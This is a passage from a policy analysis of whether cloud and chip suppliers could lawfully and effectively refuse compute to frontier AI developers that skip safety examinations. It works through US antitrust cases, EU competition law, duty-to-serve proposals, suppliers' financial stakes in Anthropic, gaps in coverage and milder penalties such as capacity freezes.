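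Even a company with monopoly power has few duties to deal with others. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), an AT&T customer complained that Verizon gave rival phone companies poor access to its network. A telecoms law required Verizon to share the network, but the Supreme Court held that antitrust law didn't add a separate duty to do so. The Court worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and leave judges to set prices and terms.

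The Court kept a narrow exception from a 1985 case about skiing in Aspen, Colorado. For years, the owner of three of the area's four ski mountains had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full price. It gave up profitable sales, apparently to weaken a competitor.

Google could face a similar claim from Anthropic, its customer and competitor, if a court found that Google had enough market power. If Google cut Anthropic off for failing an audit that Google DeepMind had never taken, a judge might suspect that the audit was a pretext.

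Nvidia is more likely than any cloud company to count as dominant. But Nvidia wouldn't shut out other chip makers by requiring a safety audit, the way it might by requiring a developer to stop buying AMD chips.

### When suppliers agree to refuse

Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds, such as price-fixing, are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification. A group boycott can fall into either category, and four Supreme Court decisions help show which.

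#### A news agency that kept out competitors

*Associated Press v. United States*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1945, was a case against a news agency and some of its more than 1,200 member newspapers. Members could not sell their news to non-members, and the papers that accepted this restriction accounted for about 83% of the country's daily circulation.

A newspaper could join easily if it competed with no member. If a competing member objected, the applicant had to win a majority vote of the members and pay 10% of everything the agency had collected from the applicant's competitors in that field since October 1900. A new morning paper in New York would have had to pay about $1.43 million.

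The U.S. Supreme Court held that these rules were illegal on their face. The agency pointed out that other news services existed and that some papers managed without it, but the Court said the rules could be illegal even if the agency's news wasn't indispensable. So three hyperscalers that jointly refused a developer would not be legally safe just because the developer could still try Oracle or a neocloud.

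The Court also approved an order that let the agency keep conditions for admission. Members could not impose or waive conditions for their own competitors, and the agency had to ignore how a new member would affect competition. This suggests that an admission system for developers could be lawful if competitors didn't control it.

#### A stock exchange that gave no reasons

Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas that relied on direct telephone lines to members of the New York Stock Exchange. The exchange temporarily approved the lines in 1958. In February 1959, without warning Silver, it ordered its members to disconnect them, and it repeatedly refused to tell him why. His side said that one firm soon stopped operating and the other shrank.

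In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone connections to Silver, a nonmember dealer. The U.S. Supreme Court called this a group boycott that would ordinarily be illegal *per se*. But Congress had told exchanges to regulate their members, which included deciding whether members could safely deal with outsiders. To apply both laws, the Court held that antitrust law gave way only as far as necessary to make the securities law work. Refusing Silver an explanation and a hearing wasn't necessary, so the exchange lost.

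At the time, the SEC could not review the exchange's individual decisions. The U.S. Supreme Court said the question of an exemption from antitrust law would be different if an agency had that power. In 1975 it held in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commission rates, which the SEC actively supervised.

In an AI admission system, written notice and a hearing would matter, but they would not by themselves make a boycott lawful. Unlike the exchange in *Silver*, which had a legal duty to police its members, cloud companies have no legal duty to police developers.

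#### A buying group without much power

*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) involved about 100 office-supply shops that bought goods together. The group expelled Pacific Stationery without notice or a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the group at the members' prices, but it lost its yearly share of the group's profits, which had recently been about $10,000.

The Court refused to treat the expulsion as illegal *per se*. It said joint buying can lower costs and that Pacific first had to show that the group had market power or exclusive access to something shops needed to compete. The lack of a hearing didn't change this, because no special law gave the group powers like those of the stock exchange.

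Suppliers of frontier compute would find it much harder to make this argument, because a developer could carry on without $10,000 in discounts but might be unable to compete without access to 100,000 chips.

#### Engineers who argued that competition was dangerous

The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

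Under that decision, suppliers can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition in AI is too dangerous. They could still argue that the restraint helps competition, perhaps because a common certificate lets customers compare developers' safety. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to safety arguments about frontier AI, where the harms could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't party to any contract. This will remain uncertain until a court decides such a case.

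Courts accept safety standards in principle. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic pipes. The proposal to approve them lost by 394 votes to 390, and the Supreme Court refused to shield the steel companies from antitrust liability. It said private standards can benefit competition if they rest on experts' judgment and the process guards against companies that want to block competitors. An AI standards body would need similar safeguards, for instance against a developer that wanted an expensive test because only its rivals would struggle to pass.

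### Three refusals compared

#### One cloud supplier demands an audit

If Amazon alone asked the developer in the opening case for an audit and the developer rejected it, Amazon could probably refuse to sign a new contract. Amazon receives 26% of the world's cloud spending, well below the share at which US courts usually find monopoly power. An existing contract might still oblige it to keep supplying the developer.

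The developer might argue that the real market is much smaller than all cloud computing. If only two companies had 100,000 chips available that quarter, Amazon's share would be very different. Even then, the developer would have to overcome *Trinko*.

Microsoft could adopt the same rule a month later without breaking section 1, because the law allows companies to copy each other. But if Amazon had written to Microsoft promising to keep the rule as long as Microsoft did, the developer would have good evidence of an agreement.

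Nvidia could also create an agreement by acting as a go-between. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Toys "R" Us had organised a boycott of warehouse clubs. The retailer had persuaded toy makers to restrict their sales to the clubs by assuring each that its competitors would do the same. Nvidia would risk a similar finding if it persuaded each hyperscaler to refuse unexamined developers by promising that the other two would also refuse them.

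#### Three hyperscalers adopt a common rule

Suppose Amazon, Microsoft and Google agree not to rent large clusters to any developer without a safety certificate. The three receive 61% of cloud spending and sell their own AI models, so a developer they refused could argue that competitors with market power had blocked its access to computing power it needed.

The suppliers would reply that they were applying a safety standard rather than attacking a rival. A court might then use the rule of reason, but the result would be hard to predict. The decisions above suggest that it would depend heavily on the details of the suppliers' standard.

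| Choice | Easier to defend | Harder to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines developers | Independent experts | Staff of suppliers that sell competing models |
| Whom the rule covers | All developers above a compute threshold, including suppliers' own laboratories | Outside developers only |
| What examiners ask about | Safety tests and security | Prices, customers and product plans |
| What a refused developer gets | Written reasons and a hearing | A notice that it has failed |
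| What suppliers do with the result | Each decides for itself | All must refuse |

The last choice is the most difficult. If each supplier is free to ignore a failed examination, the developer may find one willing to supply it, but a binding promise to refuse is much more likely to count as a boycott.

Felstead finds the same problem in proposals for AI developers to pause together. Commitments, notifications, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help to prove that competitors made an agreement. If each developer instead signed a separate contract with a shared auditor, he thinks the arrangement would be easier to defend than a direct agreement, though it could still work like one. Suppliers that each signed a contract with the same examiner would be in a similar position.

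A company that wins an antitrust case can collect three times its losses. If the refused developer proved it had lost $2 billion, the suppliers would owe it $6 billion. Each supplier could be liable for the whole amount, so even a small chance of losing might deter a supplier from refusing.

#### A statutory body orders the refusal

Felstead says the antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress created a body with the power to order suppliers to refuse a developer, because companies that comply with a binding legal duty aren't conspiring.

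Suppliers would still need to stay within the order. If the body told them to stop a developer's training runs and they also agreed to stop hosting its finished models, the order would not cover their refusal to host. Congress could prevent disputes by stating exactly which joint actions it exempts.

A state has less freedom to give companies this power. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which was made up mostly of practising dentists and had ordered people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. The board could not rely on the state's immunity from antitrust law because the state did not actively supervise its decisions. If California let a board of cloud executives decide which developers could rent chips, it would have to actively supervise those decisions for the board to be immune.

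### Ways to protect suppliers

#### Guidance from the antitrust agencies

Companies have lost much of the official advice they once had on working with competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on such collaborations in December 2024, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. The agencies said the guidelines relied on outdated methods and did not address technologies such as AI.

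In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance. The Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026) gave the public until 21 May to respond. Its topics include conditional dealing, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, asked for guidance specifically on AI safety and security.

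AI developers are already unsure whether the law allows much milder forms of cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information about attempts to copy their models, but didn't know how much they could lawfully share. Suppliers would presumably be more nervous about agreeing to refuse a customer.

The agencies could issue new guidance stating that they would judge a safety condition under the rule of reason. But the guidance would not bind state attorneys general or stop a refused developer from suing.

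#### An exemption from Congress

Congress has written narrow exemptions before. A Lawfare article suggests that Congress could copy the one that lets companies share information about cyber threats. But that exemption covers only sharing, and suppliers would also need permission to act on what they learned, for instance by refusing a developer whose certificate had expired.

A 2004 law gives organisations that write voluntary standards some protection from antitrust liability. If they notify the government, they pay only for the harm they cause rather than triple damages, and courts judge their work under the rule of reason. The law also covers checking whether products meet the standards, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part. An AI standards body might therefore benefit, but cloud companies that jointly enforced its standards would still be exposed to antitrust claims.

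Thomas wanted Congress to include an antitrust exception for safety coordination in the law creating his AI version of FINRA. To support a compute condition, the exception would also have to cover suppliers, because they would not be members of that body.

#### The Defense Production Act

Thomas suggests that, until Congress acts, the president use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. Section 708 of the Act can protect companies from antitrust claims when they make and carry out such an agreement. The president could presumably invite suppliers to join as well.

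The government would first have to find a threat to national defence or the country's preparations for it. The attorney general would then have to conclude, after consulting the head of the FTC, that no agreement less harmful to competition could achieve the same purpose. Officials supervise the meetings and keep records of them. An agreement lasts up to five years, after which the government can renew it.

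The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to sponsor an agreement among companies that made and distributed medical supplies for the pandemic. The agreement let them discuss shortages and coordinate deliveries in ways that antitrust law might otherwise have prevented.

A supplier loses the protection if it acts in order to violate antitrust law. Section 708 also provides a defence to some claims for breach of contract, but only for actions taken during an emergency. A cloud company that ended a three-year contract early outside an emergency might escape an antitrust claim but still owe the developer damages. Because the agreement is voluntary, a supplier that wanted the developer's business could decline to join.

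### How much power can a private body have?

Congress can't let an industry body decide on its own who gets chips, because the private nondelegation doctrine limits the power that Congress can give to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers set wages and hours for others. Four years later, it upheld a system in which private boards proposed coal prices but a government commission set them.

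Thomas says this doctrine is why an agency would have to approve his proposed body's rules, and notes that some courts also seem to require that the agency be able to edit them. He adds that giving the body sole power to enforce the rules might also be unconstitutional.

*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) shows how the doctrine can apply. FINRA had ordered Alpine, a brokerage firm, to stop certain practices and then tried to expel it through a fast-track process for disobeying. The appeals court thought Alpine was likely to win because expulsion could put it out of business before any government body had reviewed the decision. The court let FINRA continue the proceedings but not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case or the time to seek review had run out. The ruling was preliminary, and the court did not decide whether FINRA's other powers were constitutional.

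The illustrative design in the previous section mostly avoids Alpine's problem, because suppliers withdraw existing chips only after the developer has had a chance to appeal to the agency. But it stops the developer from adding chips during the appeal. A developer could argue that a freeze of several months would ruin it as surely as expulsion would. The agency could reduce the risk by approving each freeze before it began.

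The levy on compute has better support. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a fund that collects fees from telecoms companies to help pay for telephone and internet access. A private company calculates figures used to set the fee, but the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision. An AI body could likewise propose the levy if an agency had to approve it.

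### Pressure from officials

Officials might also press suppliers informally. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York, told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the case to continue, though at that stage it had to assume the accusations were true. Under the First Amendment, officials can criticise a group and try to persuade companies to stop doing business with it, but they can't threaten those companies to punish the group's speech.

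Suppose an official who decides on Amazon's export licences asks the company to stop serving a developer. If the developer has just criticised the president and the official hints that Amazon's licences may depend on its answer, the case would look much like *Vullo*. If the official's only concern was a failed test for biological risks, the developer would have a weaker free-speech claim, but it could still argue that the official had no legal power to make the demand.

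The voluntary White House accord could raise the same issue. If officials threatened Nvidia to make it stop supplying a developer that had dismissed its auditor, the developer could ask a court to decide whether Nvidia had really acted by choice.

### The European Union

EU competition law similarly distinguishes between agreements and the conduct of one company. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and Article 102 prohibits a company from abusing a dominant position. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for breaking either rule.

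#### Joint refusals

An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful under Article 101 if it improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, includes only necessary restrictions, and leaves room for competition. The requirement to give consumers a fair share could be a problem for suppliers. A safer model might benefit everyone, but the Commission's guidelines generally expect the customers in the affected market to share substantially in a wider social benefit.

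Hyperscalers that wanted to set conditions for competing AI developers would probably have to meet standards similar to those the EU's highest court set for football's governing bodies in *European Superleague Company* (2023). FIFA and UEFA run competitions and also decide whether clubs can play in new rival ones. The court held that they could not have this power without transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria, and that penalties had to be proportionate.

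#### Refusals by a dominant supplier

A company can be dominant in the EU with a smaller market share than US courts usually require for a monopoly, sometimes around 40%. Even a dominant company often has no duty to supply a competitor. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery service. The court said the refusal would be an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the smaller paper, it had no objective justification, and the service had no real substitute.

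The court limited that test in 2025, in a case about Google's refusal to make Android Auto, its software for car screens, work with an app for charging electric cars. The app's owner did not have to prove that access was indispensable, because Google had built the platform for other companies' apps as well as its own. Cloud companies also build their services for other companies to use, so a developer might rely on this decision. But the court accepted that Google could refuse if access would endanger the platform's security.

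That exception covers the supplier's own system, but not every danger a customer might pose to the public. Hilti, which makes nail guns, tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails, saying they were unsafe. In 1991 an EU court ruled that a dominant company shouldn't act on its own initiative against products it considers dangerous, since public authorities could enforce the safety laws. A court might rule the same way against a dominant cloud supplier that refused a developer because of its own safety judgment.

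If EU law required the refusal and left the supplier no choice, the supplier would not break either article by complying.

### A duty to serve

Some people who worry about the power of cloud companies want to limit their freedom to turn customers away. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) discuss tools that include open access and non-discrimination rules. They expect rules set in advance to work better than antitrust lawsuits brought after the harm.

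*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) turns the idea into a draft bill. A cloud company could not discriminate among "similarly situated users" in access, price or quality of service, and would have to publish its policies on denying service. The rules would also cover customers in which the cloud company had invested, so Google could not use its stake in Anthropic as a reason to give Anthropic scarce chips ahead of another developer.

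US law has imposed such duties on railways since 1887 and on telephone companies since 1934, though Ramzanali acknowledges that courts have viewed the duties less favourably in recent decades.

#### Could a duty to serve allow a safety condition?

The draft bill doesn't specify whether a developer that has passed a safety examination is similarly situated to one that refused to take it. If it is, a cloud company would have to serve both; otherwise, the company could reject the one that refused. Publishing the examination requirement in advance and applying it to every large developer would help the cloud company, but a court might still ask why a safety certificate mattered to renting chips.

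Railways have faced a similar question about dangerous cargo. In 2009 Union Pacific asked the federal railway regulator to excuse it from quoting prices for some long-distance shipments of chlorine, which can kill people if it leaks. The regulator refused. A railway must carry hazardous goods on reasonable request if the shipment meets federal safety rules, even when it doesn't want the risk.

On that model, a cloud company could require a developer to meet the legal safety standard, but probably could not set a stricter one. That limit would protect developers from a supplier that used safety as an excuse to hurt a competitor. But if the legal standard were weak or missing, the cloud company might have to serve a developer it considered reckless.

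Ramzanali doesn't propose such a standard. His bill would direct the Commerce Department to finish its 2024 rule on identifying foreign cloud customers but to drop the rule's reporting requirement for training large AI models.

The bill would also bar companies that sell cloud infrastructure from owning a business that develops AI models, except for models they use only to improve their own operations. This could make a safety condition easier to defend, because Google's cloud division would have no AI lab of its own to protect if it refused Anthropic. But the bill doesn't cover companies that use only their own computing, so Meta, for example, could keep training models without going through a cloud supplier.

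Congress could combine the two policies by requiring cloud companies to serve every developer with a valid safety certificate and to refuse large training runs for developers without one. Amazon would then have to serve a certified competitor, and an uncertified developer could not sue Amazon for discrimination.

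## Would suppliers refuse a large customer, and would refusal work?

Suppliers have strong financial reasons not to refuse a frontier developer, because they would lose large sums and would probably pay only part of the cost of an AI disaster. Refusal would also have little effect on developers that own their data centres, and developers that rent could get around it if even one supplier with spare chips served them. A pause on new chips would be easier to carry out than a complete cut-off. Suppliers could also use the power to refuse reckless developers against competitors or critics.

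### Stakes, spending commitments and rival models

In January 2025, staff of the Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested billions of dollars, and the developers had agreed to spend a large part of that money on the investors' own cloud services, which would return it to the investors as revenue. The staff also found that some agreements gave the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information about the developers.

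The sums have grown much larger since then. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the stakes and commitments of its two largest cloud suppliers. The figure for Microsoft's contract comes from a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes.

| Supplier | Share of Anthropic | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | Competing models |
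|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6%, worth about $161 billion | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | Nova |
| Google | 13.4%, worth about $147 billion | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Gemini |
| Microsoft | A small stake | $31 billion | OpenAI's, as an investor |
| SpaceX | None reported | Up to $120.5 billion by 2029, if neither side leaves early | Grok |

OpenAI has a similar arrangement with Microsoft, which held about 27% of the company after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. OpenAI agreed at the same time to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

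Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) calls these financial relationships increasingly circular. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, which has promised to spend several times as much on Amazon's cloud. If investors expect the extra chips to help Anthropic grow, Amazon's stake becomes more valuable, and Amazon reports the increase as a gain. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon reported gains of $62.9 billion on its private investments, mostly from Anthropic.

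Chip suppliers now also have a stake in Anthropic. Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of its shares alongside the public offering, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC also took part, according to Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic*. Some suppliers lend to Anthropic too. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* puts the potential financing from Broadcom at $42 billion. A lender that withheld chips would make it harder for Anthropic to repay the loan.

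Amazon and Google can't use their shares to make Anthropic more careful, because the shares carry no votes. Anthropic created this class of stock mainly for what its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls "strategic business partners". Amazon and Google have more influence over Anthropic by supplying its chips than by owning its shares.

Cloud companies also earn commission on Claude. Sales through their marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Reuters estimates that they kept about 16% of such sales in 2025. If Amazon switched off the chips that run Claude, it would lose rent and commission, and many of its cloud customers would lose a product they use.

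One supplier's refusal could hurt the others. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to cloud computing, while many of its own customers can leave with little or no notice. If a refusal made Claude unreliable and customers left, Anthropic might struggle to pay its remaining suppliers. Those suppliers would have a reason to press the first one to end its refusal.

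### How much SpaceX depends on Anthropic

SpaceX has no reported stake in Anthropic, but it appears to depend heavily on Anthropic's payments for computing power. A single customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX's filing calls it only "Customer B", but Bloomberg, citing an unnamed person, identified it as Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). The identification is plausible because the customer buys computing power and the filing implies payments on the scale of Anthropic's contracts. SpaceX's next-largest customer provided 16.6%, according to Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*.

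Anthropic's payments will rise as SpaceX delivers more chips, but SpaceX expects to grow too. An analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI expects Anthropic to account for 25% to 28% of SpaceX's forecast revenue in the first quarter of 2027 (*SpaceX-Aktie vor Mega-Rally*, from the German site finanzen.net).

If Anthropic left, SpaceX could use some of the chips for its own Grok models. A neocloud without an AI laboratory would have to find a new customer before its next loan payment. Musk has written that lenders have almost stopped financing companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. He was promoting SpaceX over its competitors, but if he is right, a neocloud that refused its main customer might not survive.

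### When would refusal pay?

A simple calculation shows how unattractive refusal can be. Suppose a supplier earns $15 billion a year from a developer, as SpaceX would have from its original contract with Anthropic. If the developer's AI caused a disaster, the supplier would have to bear $100 billion of the cost. Assume that refusing the developer removes this risk and that the supplier cares only about money. It gains from refusing if:

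yearly chance of disaster × $100 billion > $15 billion

The chance of a disaster would have to exceed 15% a year. At 15%, the chance of at least one within five years would be about 56%. Few people would want action to wait until the danger was that large.

The threshold depends on the supplier's revenue and its share of the damage. SpaceX would earn $37.2 billion a year from Anthropic at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

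| Cost the supplier would bear | Refusal pays above this yearly chance, if it earns $15 billion | If it earns $37.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Never | Never |
| $100 billion | 15% | 37.2% |
| $500 billion | 3% | 7.4% |
| $1 trillion | 1.5% | 3.7% |

Even $100 billion may be far too high, because courts have not settled whether a cloud company is liable for what a customer's AI does. A supplier that expected to pay nothing would have no reason in this calculation to refuse. A company also can't pay more than it is worth. SpaceX's market value is about $2 trillion, so a disaster that caused far more damage than that would not give it a proportionately larger reason to be careful.

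The public would want the supplier to refuse sooner. If a disaster cost $1 trillion and the supplier bore a tenth of it, the supplier would refuse only once the chance of disaster reached 15%. Someone who weighed the full damage against the same lost rent would refuse at 1.5%, though that person should also count what the developer's users would lose.

#### Profit and resale

Revenue overstates the supplier's loss, because serving a customer costs money. SpaceX's AI division made $431 million of operating income on $7.56 billion of revenue in the third quarter, a margin of 5.7%, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*. At that margin, $15 billion of revenue would yield about $855 million of profit, and the threshold would fall from 15% to about 0.9%.

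But this margin is a poor estimate of what a supplier would lose by refusing. It covers the whole division, which also includes Grok and the coding company Cursor, and a supplier that loses a tenant still has to pay for chips it has already bought. It saves mainly on electricity and some staff. If those savings came to a fifth of the rent, the supplier would lose $12 billion a year, and the threshold would be 12%.

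Reselling the capacity could reduce the loss much more. If the chips sat idle for three months and then brought in the same rent, the supplier would lose $3.75 billion in the first year, before any savings, and the threshold would be 3.75%. If other developers were already waiting for chips, the supplier might lose almost nothing by refusing. A supplier is therefore much freer to refuse during a shortage than when it has chips to spare.

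#### Reputation and shares

Refusing a large customer could help or hurt a supplier's reputation. Other customers might leave after a disaster on its machines, but they might also leave after a refusal if they feared being refused next. A published rule would reassure them more than a sudden decision about one company.

The calculation changes if the supplier owns shares in the developer. Amazon can expect about $11 billion a year from Anthropic on average, and we again assume it would bear $100 billion of the cost of a disaster. Without its shares, Amazon would be better off refusing if the annual chance of disaster were above 11%. If a disaster also made its $161 billion of Anthropic shares worthless, Amazon would lose $261 billion, which gives it a stronger reason to prevent one. But refusing would also reduce the value of those shares.

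If Amazon's shares in Anthropic lost a tenth of their value, refusing would cost Amazon about $27 billion in the first year, and the threshold would be about 10%. If they lost half, refusing would cost more than $91 billion, and the threshold would rise to 35%. Owning the shares would therefore hardly affect whether Amazon imposed a mild penalty, but would strongly discourage it from imposing one that might ruin Anthropic.

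Amazon could absorb such a loss. Shortly before Anthropic set its share price, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* estimated that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth around 5% of Amazon's market value.

All these figures are based on the assumption that refusal removes the supplier's risk. If the developer rents the same chips elsewhere, refusal may still remove the first supplier's risk, since the new supplier would then face any claims, but the public would be in as much danger as before.

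### Which developers would a condition miss?

A cloud condition applies to chips that a developer rents, while a chip condition applies to new chip sales to the developer or its cloud provider. Together they would cover much, but far from all, of the compute that frontier developers use.

| Developer | What a cloud condition reaches | What a chip condition reaches | What both could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
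| OpenAI | Nearly all its compute | New chips for its cloud suppliers | Little at present |
| Anthropic | Most of its compute | New chips, if every designer it uses takes part | Chips already in data centres it leases directly |
| Google DeepMind | Nothing, unless internal use counts | Chips that Google buys from others | Google's own TPUs |
| Meta | The part it rents | New chips it buys | Chips it already owns |
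| SpaceXAI | Nothing, unless internal use counts | New chips it buys | Chips it already owns |
| Chinese developers that use Chinese chips at home | Nothing | Nothing | All of it |

Google DeepMind would be the largest gap in a voluntary condition's coverage of the American companies, because Google would have to refuse to supply itself. TSMC is the one other company that could withhold Google's chips. It makes most advanced AI chips, including TPUs, so a condition on its sales would cover nearly every frontier developer outside China. But TSMC makes chips months before a developer uses them and often doesn't know which developer that will be, so a government or an examiner would need to tell it whose orders to hold back.

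Anthropic understandably wants to depend less on suppliers that compete with it. Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, it leases computing capacity, and other companies provide the land, power and data-centre operations. UA.News puts the payments under a five-year lease at $125.2 billion. A rule written for cloud services might not cover such a lease, so a developer could move partly out of the rule's reach for ordinary business reasons.

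Anthropic has also built software that spreads its work across chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. This makes a refusal by any one of these companies less serious, though Anthropic would still need somewhere to run the work.

A condition on chip sales also leaves developers with the chips they already own. At 40% utilisation, the chips that SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than five days. If Nvidia stopped selling to SpaceX, SpaceX could keep training large models, but it would fall behind as competitors installed newer chips.

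Foreign suppliers are the hardest gap to close. Huawei and Cambricon sell AI chips in China, and a developer that uses only their chips has no contract in which an American supplier could set conditions. A US condition could also give developers in other countries a reason to buy Chinese chips, especially if they thought Washington might change the condition for political reasons. The size of this effect would depend on how many chips Chinese companies could make beyond what China needs.

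### How one supplier can defeat a joint rule

Suppose Amazon, Microsoft and Google refuse the developer in the opening case because it won't accept examiners, but a fourth company that doesn't follow the rule has 100,000 suitable chips idle. The developer signs with that company, perhaps loses a few weeks, and trains its model anyway.

The fourth company has good reason to accept. SpaceX's original contract with Anthropic works out to about $3,850 per chip per month. At that price, 100,000 idle chips would bring in $385 million a month. The company could probably charge more, since the developer has few alternatives. As more suppliers adopt the rule, staying out becomes more profitable. A supplier that adopted it may soon want to abandon it, because its refusal has only moved the rental income to a competitor.

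The rule can still work if it raises the developer's costs. The remaining supplier might have slower chips, weaker security or a data centre far from the developer's other machines. A developer that expected to pay an extra $1 billion might prefer to let in the examiners, but it might pay if it feared what they would find.

This changes when chips are scarce. If customers have already booked all of the fourth company's chips, it can serve the developer only by breaking another contract or building more capacity. Building takes many months and requires new chips, which the company may be unable to get. The developer would have to wait, so the other three suppliers could keep it from training even if the fourth did not join them.

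Scarcity also reduces the revenue the three would lose by refusing a developer, because other customers want their chips. A joint rule is therefore strongest when compute is scarce and weakens when suppliers have excess capacity. A rule that held in 2026 might fail after a fall in demand, when developers under financial pressure would also be most tempted to save money on testing.

Nvidia could strengthen the rule by refusing to sell new chips to a cloud company that stayed out. But as the biggest seller, it has little commercial reason to turn away buyers, and an agreement to do so would carry the same legal risks as any other joint refusal. A law covering every supplier in a country would remove the advantage of staying out, at least within that country.

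### What a cut-off would do

#### Lost service

Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and about 250 spend $10 million or more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. If Anthropic's suppliers switched off its chips overnight, those customers would lose Claude, even if they had no part in the dispute.

Another developer could serve some of the customers who lost access, perhaps with the same chips. But a bank that has built its fraud checks around Claude couldn't safely switch right away. It would first need to rewrite its instructions for a different model and test whether that model makes different mistakes. Many customers would be switching at the same time, in a market that may already have had no spare compute.

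#### Interrupted security work

A developer also uses compute to watch for criminals who misuse its models and to investigate attacks on its own systems. In the imaginary company that Dean and Larsen describe, monitoring for misuse takes 4% of compute. If a supplier halved the number of chips that company could use and let it choose what to cut, the company might protect the services that earn money and drop safety research. An order to cut training would therefore need to list the work the developer must keep running.

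A sudden cut-off might prevent the developer from fixing the problem that caused it. Suppose examiners find that a model gives dangerous help with biology. The developer may need thousands of chips to retrain the model and test it again. Without any chips, it can stop offering the model, but it can't show that a repair works. Its security staff could also lose access to logs on the supplier's machines while tracing a break-in.

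#### A threat few would believe

A supplier would find it hard to threaten a complete cut-off convincingly, because it would lose the developer's rent, its other customers would complain, and officials might intervene to keep hospitals and banks running. A developer that knows this may conclude that nobody will carry out the threat.

A smaller penalty can deter a developer more effectively than a cut-off if the developer thinks the smaller penalty is much more likely. Suppose a developer would save $1 billion by skipping tests. A cut-off would cost it $50 billion, but it thinks there is only a 1% chance that suppliers would go through with one. The expected penalty is $500 million, so skipping the tests still looks profitable. If it instead faced a 50% chance of a $5 billion penalty, the expected penalty would be $2.5 billion, which is more than it would save.

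### Smaller penalties

A supplier or examining body has several milder options, and could use them in order.

| Penalty | Effect on the developer | Effect on its users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent examinations | Extra work and scrutiny | None | Little cost to a rich developer |
| A deposit or fine | Loses money | Little | Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in June |
| No new capacity | Falls behind competitors | Slower or scarcer service as demand grows | Existing chips keep running |
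| Fewer chips for training | Must delay or shrink its next model | Little at first | The supplier must tell training from other work |
| Complete cut-off | Stops nearly all work | Lose the service | Hard to believe and hard to reverse |

A freeze on new capacity is probably the most useful of these against a developer that is still growing. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's capacity doubled about every seven and a half months. At that rate, a developer that kept all its existing machines running but got no new chips for six months would end up with 57% of the compute it would otherwise have had.

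The compute figure may overstate how far the developer falls behind. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, so a developer might keep improving its methods during a freeze. It could also move chips from serving customers to training. A freeze therefore works better as pressure to complete an examination than as a response to immediate danger. If a training run is dangerous, someone has to stop the developer from continuing it on the chips it already has.

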